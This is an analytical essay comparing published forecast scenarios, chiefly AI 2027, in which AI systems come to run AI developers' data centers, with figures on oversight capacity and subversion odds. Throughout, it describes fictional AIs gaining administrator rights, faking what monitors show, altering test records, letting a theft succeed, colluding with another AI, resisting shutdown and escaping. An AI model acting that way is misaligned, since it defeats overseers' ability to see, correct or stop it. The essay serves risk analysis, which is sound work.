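# Forecast scenarios in which AI systems come to run AI developers' data centers

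## What the scenarios are and what running a data center involves

Several forecasters and AI safety researchers have recently published scenarios, with specific dates in the near future, in which an AI company automates its own research and then lets its AI systems manage the computers they run on. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. In one of its two endings, the AI systems are misaligned, meaning their goals differ from the ones their developers tried to give them, and the company's staff lose the power to stop them.

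A scenario is a story about the future, with dates, that a writer uses to make assumptions concrete. Only some writers offer theirs as a forecast. The event that matters most here is the handover, when human staff pass some or all of the work of running a cluster, or its security, to AI systems. A cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that works as one machine, whether in one data center or several. How likely a handover is, and how much it would matter, depends a good deal on what the people who run a cluster do.

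### What the clusters are for

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, uses its chips for several things at once. Some chips train new models, and some run experiments that researchers use to work out how to train the next one. The rest run existing models, which answer paying customers, write training material for later models, and increasingly work as coding and research assistants inside the company.

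*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads AI development in the US. In late 2025 its cluster is a network of campuses across the country with the computing power of 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. The cluster draws 2 gigawatts and has cost $100 billion so far. Fiber lines let the campuses work almost as if they stood side by side. By March 2027, three huge data centers only run copies of the current model to produce training data, while two more update the model.

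All these uses compete for the same chips, so whoever allocates the chips has a large say in what the company finds out and how soon. Even a small share of the chips matters. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the story, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing budget to run about 200,000 copies of its 2027 model at 30 times human thinking speed. At that rate, 0.1% of the budget would run more than 3,000 copies.

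### Four kinds of work

The physical side of running a data center covers the power supply, cooling, cabling and the repair of broken parts. Software can adjust a cooling system, but someone still has to pull a dead board out of a rack, and parts fail often. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes research on such failures, including an analysis of 11 months of records from two clusters. The records cover more than 150 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 19,000 chips running continuously. In *AI 2027*, physical work is what people keep doing longest. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described its plot in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk. In his account, robots that build more robots arrive in 2028, the year after AI overtakes humans at research.

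Cluster operations means scheduling jobs, allocating computing power, and finding and fixing faults. A large training job runs on thousands of chips that work in step for weeks, so one slow chip can hold up the rest until somebody finds it. Companies already use software that detects faulty components and starts recovery automatically, and language models have begun to help diagnose faults. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clusters of more than 10,000 chips. Engineers still confirm the root cause of a fault, but the paper reports that in early trials AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools) cut the average diagnosis from tens of minutes to a few. In *SIGMA* (2025), a team of agents isolates faults while a training job is running, and engineers treat the agents' answer as an unverified hypothesis until feedback from the live system confirms it. Both papers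 are accounts by the tools' own builders, and they cover only faults. Allocating chips among research teams is a different kind of job because some teams gain at the expense of others.

Infrastructure code and access rights are less visible than the rest of the work and probably matter more. The code consists of the programs and settings that determine which software each machine runs, which accounts may log in, who may start a job, and who may read the model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model). Anyone who can edit these settings can change the rules for all the other work. A mistake in access rights can be more serious than a scheduling mistake, which wastes some chip time, because it can affect who is able to notice later mistakes.

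Security operations means watching networks and accounts for intrusion, and finding and patching weaknesses. In *AI 2027*, about 5% of OpenBrain's roughly 3,000 staff (around 150 people) do this work in early 2026, and management mostly blocks them from any measure that would slow research. Security and cluster operations conflict throughout the story. When OpenBrain wants to make theft harder, it closes most of its data centers' outside connections but has to leave fast links between the sites that are training a model, because those sites constantly exchange weights. It settles for more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. Security staff also monitor insiders, including AI systems once they work inside the cluster. A company that gives security operations to the same AI it uses for everything else is therefore relying on that AI to monitor itself.

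### Three degrees of handover

A company can hand over any of this work in stages. Under prior approval, the AI proposes a step and a human has to agree before it takes effect. Under later review, the AI acts first and humans check what it did. Under effective control, humans can no longer see, correct or stop what the AI does with the machines, even if they still have formal authority over it.

One example is a change to the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. According to *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling for AI agents, an agent may call its model 10 to 100 times for a single task, pausing in between to run code or search the web, and the working memory of one such session can occupy 2 to 12 gigabytes on the chips. Schedulers designed for single questions and answers handle this pattern badly. An AI system at a developer might come up with a better rule that keeps an agent's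 working memory in place during short pauses and sends waiting jobs elsewhere.

In the approval-first scenario, the AI writes the new rule, tests it on a small group of machines, and sends the code and results to an engineer. She reads them, asks why one team's jobs now wait longer, and approves or rejects the rule. Her review depends on how well she understands the code, but the AI lacks the access to install the rule itself, so the rule takes effect only if she approves it.

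Review afterwards reverses that default. The AI installs the rule at three in the morning, when it detects idle chips, and records the change in a log. The engineer reads the log later that morning and can undo the change. The company gets several hours of better use from expensive machines but risks running a bad rule for those hours. It has also given the AI permission to alter the scheduler. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the same drift in how people use AI assistants to shop. At first people want to confirm each purchase, but over a few years, as the assistants prove reliable, they come to let small ones through automatically. Engineers may also be unable to keep up with the log. If the AI makes forty changes a day and the engineers have time to read ten, the backlog grows by thirty a day.

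Under effective control, the AI maintains both the scheduler and the tools the engineers use to monitor it. The engineers have no separate way to check whether the chips are running the jobs shown on the display. The scheduling rule may be working well, or a small fraction of the cluster, enough for thousands of copies of the AI on the *AI 2027* figures, may be running jobs that nobody asked for. The engineers cannot tell which is the case, and they would have to rely on the AI to reverse the rule.

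A company decides whether its AI systems need approval before they act or only review afterwards. But effective control depends on who could stop whom, so AI systems can gain it without any manager's permission, even while staff still formally approve changes every day. Lifland says that in the later years of his scenario there may be "humans technically supposed to approve things", without much power, because the AI systems are so much more capable. A company's written policy is therefore weak evidence of how much control its AI systems have. A better test is whether its staff could find an unwanted change by means that the AI does not run, and then undo it.

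The degree of delegation can also differ from one kind of work to another. A developer might let an AI system run the scheduler and review its decisions afterwards, while human staff keep control of security operations and access rights and so provide an independent check. If the developer hands all three to one AI system, that check disappears, even though each decision to delegate looked modest.

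### What the authors claim for their stories

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. They aim for "predictive accuracy" but admit that much of the story is guesswork. The year in the title has caused much confusion. A note added to the online text explains that 2027 was the authors' modal year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defines the modal year as the most likely year for a milestone, and the median as the date by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of having happened. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, which the group defines as AI that matches top human experts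 at virtually all cognitive work, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

The mode and median of a forecast can differ when its probabilities trail off to one side. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 13% to 2029 and 11% to 2030, and spreads the other 40% thinly over later years and never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability passes one half only in 2030. This also helps explain why Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, says readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In the example, 2027 is the most likely year, yet an arrival then is still faster than 80% of outcomes. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, offers a reason for the long tail, which is that wars, crashes and sudden laws can slow AI down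 more than any lucky breakthrough can speed it up.

The AI Futures Project calls its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than what follows, and thinks AI could progress from research engineer to superhuman about five times faster or slower than the scenario depicts. Its *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and most of the handover comes after that month.

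Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*, and says his scenario is not a prediction. Errors in its dates therefore matter little compared with a flaw in its mechanism.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) is a variant of *AI 2027* that Steven Veld wrote with help from the original scenario's authors. The main changes are that OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it and that its misaligned model does not submit to shutdown. Veld keeps the 2027 dates because changing too much at once would "muddy the analysis", and he expects many of the same dynamics if the events took place in 2030 or 2035. The exercise only partly resembles a controlled experiment, because he also makes alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent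 and the AI more persuasive, and because the outcome depends on his judgment and that of his advisers.

The About Us page lists Clymer's story, "A History of the Future" by L Rudolf L, and "AI and Leviathan" by Samuel Hammond among those that would meet the group's bar for a $2,500 prize for alternative scenarios. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's July 2026 publication as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, so the publication sets out what the group wants rather than what it expects.

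### What a story can be evidence for

A scenario is good evidence of what its authors believe, and fair evidence that those beliefs are consistent, since a gap in the reasoning is harder to hide in a month-by-month account than in a general warning. It is poor evidence that the events will happen. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, which probably removed many blunders, but players in an exercise can only offer opinions about the future. Kokotajlo's record is better evidence, though it is one earlier success, vouched for by his co-author Alexander. Alexander points out that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario anticipated much of the next few years, but he also lists misses, such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

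Detail has a price, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a handover story needs five steps:

1. AI comes to do most of the developer's programming.
2. The developer lets it run cluster operations.
3. The developer lets it run security operations too.
4. Human checks fall so far behind that the AI has effective control.
5. The AI is misaligned.

If, for illustration, each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is about 17%, even though each step is more likely than not. Requiring them to happen in a particular year, with a 20% chance, lowers the figure to about 3%. Requiring the AI to have a particular set of goals as well, which Lifland recalls the authors giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, lowers it to below 1%. *AI 2027* is therefore unlikely to come true as written. Lifland doesn't expect it to, and he says the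 team had to fill in many details that it knew were unlikely.

A scenario that leaves out every unlikely detail is improbable too. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely course will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks his team probably included too few strange events.

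The 17% also assumes that each step remains 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened. If the first step instead raised the chance of each later step to 90%, the whole chain would come to about 46%. A critic can make almost any future look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring how some make others more likely. The 17% also covers only one route. On that route, a developer giving AI both cluster and security operations requires only the first three steps, which come to 34%, and other routes to the same outcome would add to that.

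The exercise is useful because a reader can evaluate each step separately. If good evidence showed that developers will not let AI run their security, and the third step fell from 70% to 20%, the probability of the whole chain would fall from 17% to 5%. If the evidence showed that they already do, it would rise to 24%. Such evidence would count for or against every scenario that needs the step, including Clymer's and Veld's, whatever year the writer gave it.

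## How AI 2027 hands over security and compute, step by step

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models take on one job after another between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, without anyone deciding to put an AI system in charge of the data centers. *AI 2027* mentions most of these changes in a footnote or half a sentence, because its plot is mainly about research and the race with China. The table lists the steps in date order. Its last column is an interpretation, since the scenario doesn't grade the steps.

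| When | Work that AI does | Who approves, and the reason | Degree of handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | An Agent-1 copy watches network traffic | Company leaders decide what to do about an alarm; no reason for using AI | Prior approval |
| February to March 2027 | The stolen Agent-2 raises uptime on the Chinese cluster | Nobody named; China has fewer and weaker chips | Unclear |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 writes and adds code, and starts more copies of itself | Nobody named; staff cannot keep up | Mostly later review |
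| September 2027 | Agent-4 runs cybersecurity and much of daily operations | Nobody named; its hacking skill and the threat from Chinese spies | Later review at most |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 gains autonomy in several areas, data centers among them | OpenBrain; the chance to beat China | Later review on paper |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's compute | Officials who accept nearly all its recommendations | Effective control |

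### February to June 2027

An AI system's first security job in the story is monitoring traffic. Early one morning in February 2027, a copy of Agent-1 doing this job notices an unusual transfer and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. Chinese spies have stolen the weights of Agent-2, the company's best model. People make every decision after the alert.

The monitor is less effective in the background material. In an appendix, thieves using an insider's administrator rights get the whole file out in under two hours, while live monitoring either misses them or isn't running. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month, rather than the same morning. Dean is one of the scenario's five authors, so the team's documents differ on this point. The difference hardly affects the plot, because the weights are gone either way, but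 it leaves unclear how good the authors think AI would be at detecting theft at the start.

After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. But the theft depended on an insider, which is also a reason to trust fewer people, and access soon narrows. Dean forecasts that 2,000 employees will have access to a substantial part of the company's most valuable recent research secrets at the end of 2026, 300 in April 2027, 200 in August and 100 in December. He attributes the decline to the fear of spies and the automation of research. In May, a Defense Department contract requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreign staff, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathize with AI safety and might become whistleblowers. AI 2027 describes the loss as only somewhat costly, because AI already does so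 much of the work. Those who leave presumably include some of the people most inclined to check that work.

Meanwhile, China puts the stolen model, Agent-2, to work. DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese developer, has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over weaker chips of several kinds that don't link up easily. As a result, its training code is slower and fails more often. Its scheduling also lags behind American practice. AI 2027 treats these problems as mostly a matter of effort and testing, and so well suited to Agent-2. Within a month or so, the model raises the cluster's uptime (the share of time the machines are working) and its use of the chips almost to the US level. This is the first time in the story that an AI system handles cluster operations on a large scale. Its role goes well beyond that of tools such as ARGUS and SIGMA, which look for faults and leave engineers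 to confirm them.

AI 2027 does not say who approves any of this. DeepCent's engineers might check each change before it takes effect, or they might let Agent-2 alter the scheduler and look at the results afterwards. The improvement is consistent with either arrangement. DeepCent has an unusual reason for caution, since it is running a rival's model at a site it has cut off from outside networks to keep American hackers out. AI 2027 does not say whether the engineers worry about that.

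By June, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write and test code and add it to the company's code base on their own. Staff give high-level feedback but spend most of their time trying to keep up with the copies' output. Most can no longer contribute usefully, and some do harm by micromanaging. When a researcher proposes an idea, the AI often replies at once with a report that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The best researchers still help a good deal. They work longer hours and take shifts around the clock because research would slow by half without any people.

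A footnote in an appendix describes what may be the most important change of the summer of 2027. Agent-3 decides how much computing power to use on each of its tasks, and it can create more copies of itself to get through a bottleneck. *AI 2027* mentions no approval for this. This freedom presumably covers only the 6% of computing power set aside for running Agent-3. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the scenario's background papers, puts that share at the equivalent of 600,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2027. Agent-3 only suggests how to divide the chips in the rest of the cluster. Managers hesitate to defer to it at first, but do so more readily over the following months as its short-term advice turns out well. That summer, then, people review Agent-3's use of its own share afterward, but must approve its proposals for the company's computing power in advance.

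### September 2027

Agent-4 arrives in September. Alignment researchers then circulate a memo warning that it may be working against the company, but the memo is hard to act on because Agent-4 already has significant control over OpenBrain's day-to-day operation and handles its cybersecurity. AI 2027 first mentions these duties here, after the handover has happened, and doesn't describe a meeting about it or name anyone who agreed to it.

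AI 2027 calls Agent-4 "a natural choice" for security because it is better at hacking than any human and the risk of Chinese infiltration is extreme. According to a footnote, some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, others constantly attack it to find weaknesses, and still others patch those weaknesses. One model therefore does three jobs that could otherwise have checked one another. Older AI models still read the code and report to staff, but AI 2027 doesn't mention anyone who has to approve a patch.

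Agent-4 is new in September and runs security before the month's events are over, so OpenBrain has had a few weeks at most to see how it behaves in the job. AI 2027 also leaves a gap of seven months between the Agent-1 traffic monitor and Agent-4's much larger role. Perhaps Agent-3 ran security over the summer and OpenBrain swapped in the newer model, which would make the change smaller than it looks. The scenario doesn't confirm or rule that out.

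Even sympathetic retellings leave out that Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, opens its podcast interview of Kokotajlo with a summary in which staff defer to Agent-4 the way out-of-the-loop board members nod along to a chief executive. The summary then covers the memo, the leak and the decision about whether to stop using Agent-4, but doesn't mention its security role. This makes the decision look simpler than it is, because the company would also have to replace its security team overnight.

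In September people still have a say over the machines. The safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until it has done more tests, and in one of the story's two endings the company eventually shuts the model down. But staff can at most review security and daily operations after the fact.

### Twenty-five people and 300,000 copies

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 government officials and an unspecified number of spies know about Agent-2's full capabilities in January 2027. Of the staff, 25 work on security, monitoring and control. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed.

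Each copy does 50 hours of human thinking in one hour, so together the copies do 15 million hours of thinking every hour, or about 2.5 billion in a 168-hour week. Twenty-five people working 40 hours each put in 1,000 hours a week, so the copies do about 2.5 million hours of thinking for every hour that one of those people works. Even if a person could judge an hour of AI thought in one second, she would need about 700 hours to review those 2.5 million hours.

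Most copies do research, though. If 1% handle security, that leaves 3,000 copies doing about 25 million hours of thinking a week, or 25,000 hours for each hour of staff time. If all of the roughly 150 security staff OpenBrain had in early 2026 were still there, the figure would fall to about 4,200. A company would need about 6,300 security staff, twice OpenBrain's entire workforce in early 2026, to give one hour of human attention to every hundred hours of that thinking.

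These figures are rough. The count of 25 dates from eight months before Agent-4, and the White House added an unknown number of people after the theft. Other passages in AI 2027 give Agent-4's speed as 60 times human speed and the number of copies as half a million. Using both higher figures would double the ratio, and ten times as many staff would cut it to a tenth, but people could not keep up in either case.

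A more serious objection is that supervisors don't need to read everything. Security teams have never read all of a network's traffic. Software sorts it, and people review what the software flags. A ratio of thousands to one is therefore compatible with human control, provided that people can trust the sorting. In September, copies of Agent-4 sort the network's traffic, which they also help create.

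In AI 2027, people in April need several days to double-check a day's work by Agent-3, which may mean the work of the whole Agent-3 workforce or of one copy. If it means one copy, and "several" means three, then 25 people could keep up with about eight of the 200,000 copies.

Agent-4's speed causes a separate problem, which hiring more staff would not solve. An engineer who leaves at six in the evening and returns at nine the next morning is away for 15 hours. In that time, one copy of Agent-4 does 750 hours of thinking, or nearly 19 working weeks. If she reviews its decisions only afterward, many will already depend on others made earlier that night. She might find a bad decision from the first hour and be unable to undo it without breaking everything that came after. The more work the AI does between reviews, the harder its decisions are to reverse.

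### From more autonomy to complete control

In the ending where OpenBrain races on, a joint committee of executives and officials votes to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November, after some debate about whether it can control the new model.

Agent-5 then argues for more autonomy, using teams of copies to produce prototypes and visualizations of what it could do. It could optimize power plants and data centers, develop profitable products and lobby the government. It could also work with the military on defense research and cyberattacks on China. The committee is jubilant because it sees a chance to win while DeepCent is three months behind. OpenBrain grants Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas and leaves its monitoring system in place.

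The data centers are one item in a sales pitch, and AI 2027 doesn't define "increased autonomy". It could mean that Agent-5 may adjust the cooling without asking, or that it has much larger powers, such as moving chips between projects or deciding which accounts can start a job. The scenario doesn't specify which of these powers the company has granted, or whether the committee voted on the change or merely approved of the idea.

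After that, people gradually lose control of the machines. In November they can still read all the code, but they can't understand it. According to a footnote, Agent-5 could show them faked code but does not, because the risk of detection would be too high. In December people could still probably "pull the plug" if they tried. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has complete control over OpenBrain's compute. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and the monitoring no longer works.

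The shift from delegated work to effective control therefore happens sometime between the December 2027 and mid-2028 chapters. AI 2027 gives almost no account of how it happens. It describes December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the next chapter begins about six months later. By then Agent-5, running at 200 times human speed, has gone through the equivalent of a century.

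AI 2027 is least detailed at the point where a developer would most want to know what to look for. One could defend this on the grounds that, if control slips away through many small approvals, there may be no single event to describe, and a dramatic takeover scene would misrepresent the danger. AI 2027 probably takes a similar view. Even so, a company in the position of November 2027 could not tell from the story how near it was to mid-2028, or which approval it ought to refuse.

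Dean fills part of the gap with probabilities. He defines partial subversion as an AI gaining enough computing power to run unmonitored work, while people either don't notice or can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. Full subversion means that the AI also controls the switches for a whole cluster, so people could turn it off only by physically altering the machines. His estimates for OpenBrain's best model in each month are these:

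| | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | 3% | 10% | 50% |

These estimates cover a model's chances of success if it tries, but not how likely it is to try. In the story, OpenBrain's models mostly don't need to take over the machines by force, because the company keeps giving them more to run. That may be why the models do less than the estimates suggest they could. According to a footnote to the October events, Agent-4 could probably take over some of its servers and control what staff see, yet in November Agent-5 still isn't tampering with the displays.

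The evidence for the percentages is thin. Dean began with a poll of about ten people at an online security session in January 2025, who estimated how good at hacking an AI would have to be to take control of its own servers in a well-defended data center. Their rough answer was that it would need to succeed at half of the tasks that take a top team of five about a year. He worked out that OpenBrain's models would reach this level around October 2027, then lowered the chances to allow for very strong security. His figures also assume that the length of hacking task the models can handle grows 500-fold between August and December 2027, from 400 hours to 200,000, because of the scenario's very fast pace of AI research. With slower research, the 80% would apply to a later date. Partial control might still come well before full control, but we can't tell from the poll how long the interval between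 them would be.

### Hardware, ownership and access rights

Machines on this scale need a lot of physical work. Dean forecasts that the leading developer's computing power will rise from an average of 7 million H100 equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 to 15 million in the fourth. He expects the standard Nvidia chip in 2027 to have six times the performance of an H100. Even if the fourth-quarter total came entirely from that chip, there would be 2.5 million chips to install, cool and replace. AI 2027 never mentions the people who do this work.

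Human technicians must still be replacing broken parts when Agent-5 takes complete control in mid-2028, because robot production reaches a million a month only at the end of that year. They may well take their orders from Agent-5, which by then directs factory construction by instructing human workers through phones and smart glasses. But technicians who can replace parts can also disconnect power cables, and on Dean's definition, physical shutdown remains possible even after full subversion. Agent-5's control is therefore complete only if the technicians are unwilling to act against it or nobody with authority asks them to. The scenario has plenty of detail on how Agent-5 wins over politicians but almost none on how it deals with the people in the data centers.

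AI 2027 also largely leaves out the companies that own the data centers. Dean expects the leading developer to use 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027 but to own only about 6%. On those figures, it would rent 60% to 70% of its computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. A footnote mentions that OpenBrain gets its computing power in collaboration with a large cloud provider, but the provider does nothing in the story. A real data center owner has its own staff, its own accounts on the machines and its own means of cutting off a customer. Even if OpenBrain gave Agent-5 every permission it could, Agent-5 would still lack the provider's. It would have complete control only if the provider handed over its access too or Agent-5 took it.

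AI 2027 says even less about access rights. The only person it shows with administrator rights is the insider whose credentials are used to steal Agent-2. The 250 people on the January list know what the model can do, and the privileged staff in Dean's forecast are allowed to read research secrets, but neither description shows who controls the access rights themselves. Agent-4 must have some of these rights by September, or its copies could not patch the network. The scenario doesn't specify whether one copy can give rights to another or a person has to approve each request. If a person has to approve them, staff can still limit what Agent-4 does in September. If not, the AI already controls who may overrule it, months before the scenario puts it in charge.

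AI 2027 also doesn't specify who allocates the chips after June 2027, although control over the cluster depends on this as much as on security. In Dean's forecast, research experiments take 14% of the leading developer's computing power at the start of 2027 and 35% at the end, which on his totals is an increase from about 1 million H100 equivalents to more than 5 million. Someone has to decide to give experiments five times as much hardware, and which experiments get it. In June, Agent-3 makes suggestions and people choose. By the end of the year, most people at the company can't judge the research, so their approval of its budget can't mean much.

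AI 2027 does seem to treat the date of a handover as important. In its other ending, American diplomats suspect that China's DeepCent-2 has rigged the tests that cleared it, and they ask how long it has effectively been in charge of security across China's data centers. They get no useful answer. At OpenBrain, Agent-4 had that job by September 2027 at the latest, but the scenario doesn't specify when it took over or who gave it the access.

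## How other scenarios hand over the data center

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models end up in charge of the company's machines mostly because people keep giving them more to run. In some other scenarios, an AI takes rights over the computers without permission, or does the security work it was assigned and then uses that position against its developer. In another, the AI has no plans of its own, and the danger comes from the person who gives it orders.

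### Two accounts from 2022

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned. In 2022 he published a very short story about an AI that writes code for the data center it runs on. The AI uses that work to gain administrator rights over every computer there. These rights let it change what the machines report, so the staff see only what it allows, and it can build up its power slowly through many small actions.

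Shlegeris wanted to show how little an AI has to do before people lose control. His AI does something fairly easy, rather than inventing a weapon or outwitting a government. He calls the action zero-sum because it creates nothing and only moves control from people to the AI. He accepts that the AI would eventually have to be strong enough to defend the data center against people who wanted it back, but it could put off that contest for a long time if nobody knew that anything was wrong.

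He uses "catastrophic" narrowly, to mean that the event would be unacceptable even if it happened very rarely and the AI behaved well the rest of the time. An AI's average performance is therefore a poor guide to this risk. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 code changes a day and one in a million is of this kind. The chance of at least one such change in a year is about 31%, even though the AI is an excellent programmer by any ordinary measure.

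In the discussion that followed, some readers objected that Shlegeris's story focuses too much on the AI's own data center, since an AI could also get computing power elsewhere or talk a researcher into giving it a larger share of the chips it already uses. Shlegeris accepted most of this, and later wished he had presented escape from the data center alongside control of it. A more serious objection was that the AI will not need to take administrator rights, because the most reckless developer will already have given it something close to them and put it in charge of its own training. *AI 2027*, written three years later, is closer to this second objection than to Shlegeris's story.

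In *Without specific countermeasures* (July 2022), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. During training, Magma's engineers can easily shut Alex down or restore an older version. Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to the internet and sets them to work on computer chips, robots and AI itself.

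People lose control of the data center in stages. The copies work much faster than scientists do, and can read thousands of pages in a few minutes. The more efficient chips they design let Magma run more copies on the same budget, profits from their work buy more hardware, and their AI research makes each copy more capable. Before long the data center holds what Cotra calls a "virtual civilization", which receives instructions from people and sends back software, chip designs, emails, payments and orders for chemicals.

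Researchers who try to follow all this become "increasingly lost". Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened between then and 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, such as how many widgets one factory should make in a quarter, so they reward Alex based on whether profits are rising and people seem better off. If they ask to see what a cluster is running, Alex could show them impressive but made-up records.

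In Cotra's scenario, Magma's one big decision is to put Alex to work. Its staff lose track of what the machines are doing as a result, without anyone deciding to hand over the cluster. Cotra doesn't describe who schedules the jobs or controls the accounts. The data center also matters to Alex for a reason that has no equivalent in *AI 2027*. Magma trains Alex with rewards, which are stored as numbers in a data center. An AI that cared about those numbers might seize the data center to edit them, then defend it against anyone who tried to change them back. From there, her account moves on to a takeover of the wider world.

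Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, if training based on human feedback keeps working as models grow, and if companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She assumes the race and the minimal precautions to see what would follow, and doesn't claim that either will happen. She calls the exact story very unlikely. In the future she thought most probable, progress is slower, different models specialize, and no clear line separates the laboratory from the outside world. Magma's staff would then presumably have years to get used to weaker versions, and several specialized models might check one another.

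Her description of the confused researchers needs fewer assumptions than the takeover does, because it depends on how many copies of Alex there are and how fast they work, and hardly at all on what Alex wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that people can lose control even where no AI gains it. A perfectly loyal Alex would leave Magma's researchers just as confused. They would be in no immediate danger but would have no good way to find out whether Alex was loyal.

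### Clymer's U3

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) begins in early 2025 with AI models that can operate a computer. Their developer uses them to train a far more powerful successor, U3, through loops in which the AI helps improve itself. U3 quickly automates the company's research and development. People worry about its goals and their inability to follow its internal reasoning, but they set those worries aside because of competition with other companies and countries. U3 has developed its own goals, which it hides by acting cooperative.

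Once U3 is superintelligent, it secretly gains control of the company's infrastructure and sabotages the safety measures. It then spreads to rival countries and to independent networks of machines. The original data center then matters much less, because shutting it down would no longer stop U3.

In Clymer's story, the company openly hands its research over to U3, which secretly takes control of the infrastructure. Doing the research must make this easier, since an AI that does most of a company's technical work has many legitimate reasons to access its machines, and the staff who might notice something odd work less and less with the code. But a developer in this story could refuse to let its AI run the cluster or handle security and lose control of both anyway. Evidence that real developers are keeping AI out of security operations would therefore weaken this story less than it would weaken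 *AI 2027*.

The two routes also require different levels of ability. U3 takes over the infrastructure after becoming superintelligent, whereas Shlegeris's AI needs only to be a good programmer in the right job. Dean's estimates for *AI 2027* fall in between, with a 30% chance of partial subversion in August 2027, a month before the first superhuman AI researcher arrives. If Shlegeris is right, a developer has to worry about covert control well before its AI has extraordinary abilities. On Clymer's timing, the developer has longer to prepare but faces a much more capable AI.

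### Two companies and a treaty

Steven Veld's 2026 variant of *AI 2027* contains three separate handovers. One is at DeepCent in China, which built its model Deep-1 from the stolen Agent-2. By early October 2027, Deep-1 handles security, writes the code that trains new models and decides which experiments to run. Staff still monitor its behavior, but Veld describes it as effectively running the company. Choosing the experiments amounts to deciding who gets the chips, so Deep-1 does the work that matters most for control of the machines. Veld doesn't describe how DeepCent made this arrangement or who approved it.

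At OpenBrain, Agent-4 does much of the security work, as it does in the original scenario. In September it realizes that the company may soon discover its misalignment and shut it down. It could copy its weights to outside machines, but it would then have little computing power, no powerful allies and no excuse if OpenBrain caught it. It keeps that plan in reserve. Chinese spies often try to steal weights, so Agent-4 lets the next attempt succeed and hides the signs. OpenBrain never notices, and the thieves don't realize they had help.

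Agent-4 needs no new rights to do this. Its job is to stop thefts, and it lets one happen. An outside investigator who discovered the breach might well attribute it to bad luck, because even honest security teams miss things. In the original story, a copy of Agent-1 catches the theft of Agent-2 and raises the alarm. Here, the company has given that job to the AI that wants the theft to happen.

DeepCent's staff give Deep-1 a copy of the stolen model, Agent-4, to study and warn it to look out for American tricks. But Deep-1 is misaligned too. It runs a few copies of Agent-4 outside DeepCent's monitoring, and the two models agree to work together. Soon hundreds of thousands of copies of both are at work throughout the company. The staff chose to run Agent-4, but they don't know about its alliance with Deep-1.

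Back in the US, a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment, and the government orders Agent-4 and a rival American model, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has already altered the records of its own behavior, so human scientists cannot draw a clear conclusion from the results. The President shuts it down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned, and OpenBrain gets its machines back. DeepCent later freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution but leaves Deep-1, now renamed Deep-2, in place. Agent-4 then resorts to escape, and for a while the data centers it ran play no part in the story.

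At the end of 2027, the US, China and other powers sign a treaty to limit AI. For the first few months, they shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between many of the remaining chips and station foreign inspectors in the clusters that stay open. This is the strongest physical control that people have over data centers in any of these scenarios. The governments then give up that control by agreeing to have a new AI, Consensus-1, enforce the treaty. It runs on specially made chips that can run nothing else, and by the end of 2028 it occupies most of the world's AI chips.

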